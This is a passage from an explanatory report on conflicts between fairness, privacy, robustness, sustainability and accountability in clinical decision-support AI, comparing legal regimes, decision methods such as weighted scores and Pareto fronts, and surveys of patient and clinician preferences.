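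The three legal systems also differ on whether a hospital must look for bias in the model. An American hospital that receives federal money must make reasonable efforts to identify models that use race or sex as an input and to reduce the risk of discrimination from their use. An EU hospital may, under strict conditions, use ethnicity data to look for bias, but it does not have to. A British public hospital has a general duty to consider equality, but there is no detailed rule for CDS.

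Suppose the company finds that an image reader it sells misses enlarged hearts in young women, and wants to retrain it. In the United States, it could release the new version without another application if the FDA had already approved a plan that covered the change. Britain is still preparing its approach to such plans. The European Commission has proposed letting manufacturers agree on future changes with their notified bodies, but this is not yet law, so European patients might wait longer for the correction.

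## How can conflicts between the requirements be decided?

Laws in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom mostly deal with the requirements one at a time. None of them specifies, for example, how much sensitivity a hospital may give up for privacy. Developers and hospitals have to decide such trade-offs themselves, and their options depend on the source of the conflict.

### Where the conflicts come from

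The five requirements form ten pairs, which the table below sorts by their main source of conflict. A mathematical conflict remains no matter how much data and money a hospital has. A conflict over data or computing shrinks as the hospital gets more of either. A legal conflict lasts until lawmakers change the rule or someone finds another way to comply.

| Pair | Main source | Where they conflict | Evidence |
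|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and privacy | Mathematical | Strict privacy rules out exactly equal sensitivity, and noise hides small groups | Proofs and several experiments, mostly on images |
| Fairness and robustness | Mathematical | A model that resists altered inputs may miss faint disease, which can be more common in one group | Large X-ray tests at new hospitals, but little on attacks |
| Privacy and robustness | Data | Training against attacks can fit the training patients too closely and make them easier to identify | Little on medical data |
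| Privacy and sustainability | Computing | Private training takes longer | A few measurements |
| Fairness and sustainability | Computing | Some fairness methods train many models | One large comparison, on small models |
| Robustness and sustainability | Computing | Ensembles, retraining and repeated tests use energy | Hardly tested |
| Accountability and sustainability | Computing | Logs and backups take up storage for years | Hardly tested |
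| Accountability and privacy | Legal | Investigators need detailed logs, but the GDPR limits how long hospitals may keep them | Legal analysis, few tests |
| Accountability and fairness | Legal | A vendor that redesigns an unfair older model can trigger all the AI Act's high-risk duties | Hardly tested |
| Accountability and robustness | Legal | Updates counter drift, but each needs new records and sometimes approval | Hardly tested |

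Some pairs of requirements have more than one source of conflict. Fairness and privacy have all three, but more data from small groups and the EU's new permission to use ethnicity data can ease two of them.

Three of the four pairs that researchers have hardly tested involve accountability, which has no agreed unit of measurement. Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023), in *Implementing Responsible AI*, describe ten interactions between ethical aims but leave out accountability because it is hard to quantify. They also warn that developers may settle conflicts haphazardly, by letting one principle dominate without weighing the risks and benefits.

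### Twelve trade-offs and their suggested remedies

Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues list twelve trade-offs for medical AI and suggest how to handle each one.

| Trade-off | Main suggestion |
|---|---|
| Robustness and fairness | Correct bias even if overall accuracy falls slightly, and have a mixed panel judge the loss |
| Accuracy and transparency | Let clinicians set the accuracy the model must reach |
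| Fairness and data governance | Use synthetic data after checking that they represent all groups |
| Fairness and privacy | Decide according to the use |
| Accuracy and privacy | Choose privacy methods that cost little accuracy |
| Privacy and transparency | Give explanations that do not reveal patients' details |
| Sustainability and transparency | Prefer simple models, and keep complex ones for high-risk decisions |
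| Sustainability and data governance | Combine real and synthetic data |
| Accountability and transparency | Explain both the whole model and individual results |
| Accountability and privacy | Audit without direct access to records |
| Human oversight, and robustness and fairness | Let clinicians override the model |
| Human oversight and transparency | Match the detail of explanations to the user |

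Only three of these conflicts are among the ten possible pairs of the five requirements: robustness and fairness, fairness and privacy, and accountability and privacy. Five of the others involve transparency. Sanderson and colleagues add a conflict between privacy and robustness, but neither list includes one between sustainability and fairness or between sustainability and robustness.

Most of the suggestions would reduce a conflict without deciding which requirement should take priority. The closest to a rule is the advice that privacy may take precedence over fairness in studies of whole populations, but fairness must be protected in decisions about individual treatment. A model that predicts patient deterioration fits both descriptions, because it learns from the data of thousands of patients and then affects the care of each patient it is used on, so the hospital still needs a way to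 choose between the two.

### Three models to choose from

Suppose the hospital with 10,000 admissions is comparing three versions of its deterioration model, all with a false positive rate of 10%. Model 1 has no formal privacy protection. The developer trained Models 2 and 3 with differential privacy, and started Model 3 from a pretrained model.

| Invented example | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
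|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy budget | None | ε = 8 | ε = 8 |
| Sensitivity in group A | 80% | 78% | 79% |
| Sensitivity in group B | 70% | 66% | 72% |
| Gap | 10 points | 12 points | 7 points |
| Missed patients in group A | 180 | 198 | 189 |
| Missed patients in group B | 30 | 34 | 28 |
| All missed patients | 210 | 232 | 217 |
| Energy for training | 40 kWh | 90 kWh | 150 kWh |

Compared with Model 1, Model 3 misses nine more patients in group A and two fewer in group B. It also gives the patients in the training data some protection. Generating the extra 110 kWh it needs would emit about 36 kg of carbon on the German grid, roughly as much as two MRI scans. The hospital uses that energy once, while the difference in missed patients recurs with every 10,000 admissions.

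### A weighted score

One way to choose is to give each aim a weight and add up the results:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄

Here s is a model's result on one aim, rescaled so that the worst of the three models gets 0 and the best gets 1. The weights w add up to 1. For missed patients, Model 3 gets (232 − 217) / (232 − 210) = 0.68. For privacy, Model 1 gets 0 and the other two get 1.

| Weights for missed patients, gap, privacy and energy | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
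|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 20%, 10%, 20% | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| 25% each | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.67 |

Model 1 scores highest with the first set of weights, and Model 3 scores highest with equal weights. A weighted score always produces a ranking or a tie, and it reflects how much better one model is than another. It also requires the hospital to express its priorities as numbers that others can criticise.

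Those numbers can imply trade-offs that hardly anyone would accept if they were stated plainly. In the first row, 22 missed patients are worth 0.5 and 110 kWh of electricity are worth 0.2, so the hospital is treating the electricity as equal to about nine missed patients.

The ranking can also depend on models that nobody would choose. With equal weights, Model 3 scores 0.67 and Model 1 scores 0.60. If the developer withdraws Model 2, which came last, the rescaling changes and the other two tie at 0.50. Fixed scales, such as one that gives 0 for 300 missed patients and 1 for none, would prevent this, but someone would have to justify the end points.

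### Minimum levels

The hospital could instead set levels that every model must meet. If it requires an ε of at most 8 and a gap of at most 8 points, Model 1 fails on both, Model 2 fails on the gap, and only Model 3 remains. Lower electricity use then can't make up for a failure on privacy or fairness. An auditor can also easily check whether a model meets the levels, and the hospital can write them into a contract before it sees any vendor's results.

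A bad model can meet badly chosen levels. In *Taming the Triangle*, a survey of conflicts between fairness, privacy and interpretability, Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues point out that a model that gives everyone the same answer can satisfy all three perfectly and still be useless. A less extreme model with 70% sensitivity in both groups would have no gap between them, but it would miss 300 patients, 90 more than Model 1, without identifying any more patients in group B. The hospital therefore also needs a minimum sensitivity for each group.

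With a sharp limit, small differences can also decide whether a model passes. With only 100 cases in group B, the true gap for Model 3 could be from about zero to 16 points, so it may have passed by chance. A larger test would help, as would a rule that accounts for the margin of error. If the limit were lowered to 5 points, no model would pass, and the hospital would have to commission a better one, relax the limit or do without a model.

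### The Pareto front

A third method is to discard only models that are clearly worse than another. Let fᵢ(x) be model x's result on aim i, with higher numbers meaning better results. Model x beats model y if

fᵢ(x) ≥ fᵢ(y) for every aim i, and fᵢ(x) > fᵢ(y) for at least one

A model is on the Pareto front if no other model is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. Switching between two models on the front improves one aim but worsens another, unless their results are identical. Abbaspour Onari, Grau and colleagues (2023) suggest this general approach, called multi-objective optimisation, for balancing the requirements of medical AI in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Medical Applications*, but they did not build such a system.

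The method needs no weights, so people who disagree about priorities can still agree on which models to drop. A fourth model with ε = 8, sensitivities of 78% and 70%, and 160 kWh would be dropped, because Model 3 is better on everything except privacy, where they are equal. The front also shows what must be given up for each improvement.

All three original models are on the front. Model 2 is there only because it uses 60 kWh less than Model 3, little more than the energy used by one MRI scan, yet it misses 15 more patients. The more aims a hospital counts, the fewer models it can discard in this way. Chance differences in the test results can also keep a poor model on the front or push a good one off it.

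The methods work better in combination. A hospital can first set minimum levels for what law and safety require, then discard any model that another beats on the other aims, and openly debate the remaining models. It can then use a weighted score to check what its preferred choice implies, such as how many missed patients it is accepting for a given saving. Accountability fits best as a yes-or-no minimum. For example, the hospital could reject any product that does not record which version produced each alert.

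### Who should set the levels?

In its 2019 guidelines, the European Commission's Expert Group asks decision-makers to acknowledge trade-offs between requirements openly, assess the risks to ethical principles and fundamental rights, and document the reasons for their choice. If no trade-off is ethically acceptable, the system should not go ahead in that form. A hospital could follow this advice and still let one manager decide everything without giving patients a say.

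Asking each patient for consent would not resolve these conflicts. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* (Nyrup, 2021) compares clinical software with public health measures, since an institution makes a decision that affects a whole population. Patients may be able to keep their own records out of training, but they cannot each have their own privacy parameter ε or alert threshold. If the hospital needed every patient's consent, one person could block a tool that helps thousands.

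A majority vote can override the interests of a minority. Group B makes up a tenth of the admissions, so group A could outvote it on every question. Nyrup recalls that during the AIDS crisis of the 1980s, gay activists initially resisted the reporting of infections by name. They had more reason than most people to fear exposure, and voters in the general population could easily have ignored that fear.

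Nyrup therefore recommends "accountability for reasonableness", a method that Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed in 1997 for deciding which treatments a health system or insurer should pay for. It rests on the idea that people can agree on a fair process more easily than on principles, as *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* explains. The process has to meet four conditions, which a hospital could apply to the three models as follows:

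- **Publicity:** The hospital publishes its levels and its reasons, including the fact that Model 3 misses seven more patients than Model 1.
- **Relevance:** It relies on reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant. Missed emergencies and the exposure of patients' records qualify, but a manager's friendship with the vendor does not.
- **Revision and appeals:** Patients and staff can challenge the decision, for instance when a larger test puts the gap at 12 points.
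- **Enforcement:** A regulator or another body with real power makes sure that the hospital meets the other conditions.

Daniels and Sabin aim for legitimate decisions, which are not always right. Nyrup compares this with a court, where people can accept an acquittal after a fair trial even if they believe the defendant was guilty. A patient in group A could think that the hospital should have chosen Model 1 and still accept its authority to choose Model 3. But if a process keeps producing terrible results, people also have reason to doubt its legitimacy.

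The method does not specify which reasons are relevant to digital health, and Nyrup acknowledges that someone must still work this out. Better-informed or more powerful members can also dominate a panel, so later writers have added conditions that all affected groups take part and get help to do so. A small hospital could not run such a process for every product it buys, but a regional or national body could set common levels for, say, all deterioration models, and each hospital could then check its own results against them.

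Different people should probably take the lead in setting the target for each requirement. Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues want clinicians to define the target accuracy, which makes sense because clinicians know how many false alarms a ward can handle. But clinicians do not bear the risk of a leaked diagnosis, so patients need more influence over privacy, and small patient groups need a say in how large a performance gap between groups is acceptable. Developers can explain what is technically possible, but they have a commercial interest in targets that are easy to meet.

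Some of the people affected by a decision between conflicting requirements may never have heard of it. Ferry and colleagues describe how the US Census Bureau added noise to the 2020 census results to protect privacy. Researchers later showed that the noise could lead to unfair budgets for school districts.

### What patients and clinicians put first

A panel can use surveys to learn what people care about, though the answers depend heavily on the question. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, reviewed 27 studies in which people chose between imaginary AI tools with different features. Effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of 30 settings. Privacy was the least important in five of the 11 studies that included it. Fairness was neither the most nor the least important in any of the seven studies that included it. None of the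 review's categories covers energy or the environment, so the review provides no evidence on how people would weigh sustainability.

The low ranking of privacy does not mean that patients would accept Model 1. In *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, an Australian study, privacy was the only feature with no significant effect on women's choices. But that feature described whether their data would be used only for their own care or also for wider purposes, such as improving the screening programme. It did not cover the risk of an outsider extracting their diagnosis from a model.

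Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to make six choices, each between two imaginary visits at which AI would diagnose a rash. Respondents were 32 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if its AI outperformed specialists than if it did worse than a general practitioner. A clinician's presence added 18 points, training data that represented the US population added 12, and FDA approval added 11. Respondents treated an AI trained mostly on data from wealthy white men no differently from one whose training data were undisclosed.

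A survey in Singapore seems to contradict this. Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, asked 596 people to choose between decision support systems for a hospital. Whether the doctor or the AI was responsible accounted for 31.5% of the weight in their choices, explainability for 27.7% and testing for discrimination for 15.9%. The quality of the advice accounted for only about 9%. However, every system in this survey was at least as good as a doctor, while the American survey included worse ones. People may care less about quality once they can take it for granted, so a hospital should check what range of options respondents saw before using a survey's weights in a score.

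Forcing people to choose between requirements can also change which one they favor. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a survey in which dermatology patients ranked explainability above accuracy, and British citizens' juries in which 86% to 92% of jurors preferred accuracy when they could not have both.

Explaining the technology may not bring people's views closer together. In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026), a small study at Geneva University Hospitals, participants rated the same scenarios before and after a briefing on what explanation methods can and cannot do. Their ratings hardly changed, and they still wanted human oversight.

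Several studies have asked clinicians as well as the public. For *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) sent a questionnaire to 500 doctors and 500 other adults in Sweden. In one scenario, a nurse referred 84 of 100 patients whose chest pain was a true emergency. The doctors wanted AI to refer at least 95, and the public wanted all 100. The nurse also referred 66 of every 100 patients who did not need a referral, and both groups wanted AI to lower that to 50. Only 45% of the doctors and 31% of the public replied, so the figures may not represent either group well.

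A panel could not simply adopt the public's answer. Arvidsson says in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* that an AI can easily avoid missing any serious disease: "just make it say that everyone is sick". He wants developers, medical staff and patients to discuss the balance between missed cases and false alarms openly. Developers largely set the targets now, according to *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*.

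Clinicians' views on the conflicts between requirements are less well documented. Schaff, Fischer-Hübner and colleagues explored the priorities of 11 clinicians in Sweden in *What's really important?*, but the abstract gives the study's aims and no results. The full results could suggest reasons for a panel to consider, but 11 people are too few to show what most clinicians want.

### What the numbers can miss

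In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI*, Goisauf (2025) objects to treating trustworthiness as a list of technical properties. The article draws on a workshop with 14 experts in fields including medicine, law, data science and philosophy. Goisauf argues that people ultimately trust other people and institutions, and that trust also depends on power and past experience. If developers consult only educated people who are comfortable with computers, for example, they may build a tool that others cannot use.

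The three-model example has this weakness. Suppose many patients in group B live far from the hospital, or avoid it because staff have treated them badly. Those who never arrive are not among the 10,000 admissions, so the hospital could close the gap in sensitivity and still leave the most neglected patients without care. Nyrup cites a similar concern from the scholar Ruha Benjamin, who argues that calling the problem with the American care-management algorithm "algorithmic bias" makes it sound purely technical and draws attention away from the racism in healthcare that produced it.

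Patients seem to partly share this view. Participants in *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), an Australian survey, mostly described safety as a matter of professional responsibility and oversight, and asked for clinicians to review AI-generated summaries. A hospital that strengthens differential privacy by choosing a smaller ε does not thereby provide that oversight or review.

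People easily ignore aims that nobody measures. Researchers found the racial bias in the care-management algorithm, for instance, by comparing patients' scores with their health.

Some of what Goisauf calls for is also measurable. Bracic and colleagues measured the effect of official approval, and a hospital can count how many people it admits from each neighbourhood. Power is harder to measure, but a panel can record who took part in a decision, who objected and whether the objection changed anything. Before comparing any models, the panel can also ask whether the ward needs more nurses instead of another alert.
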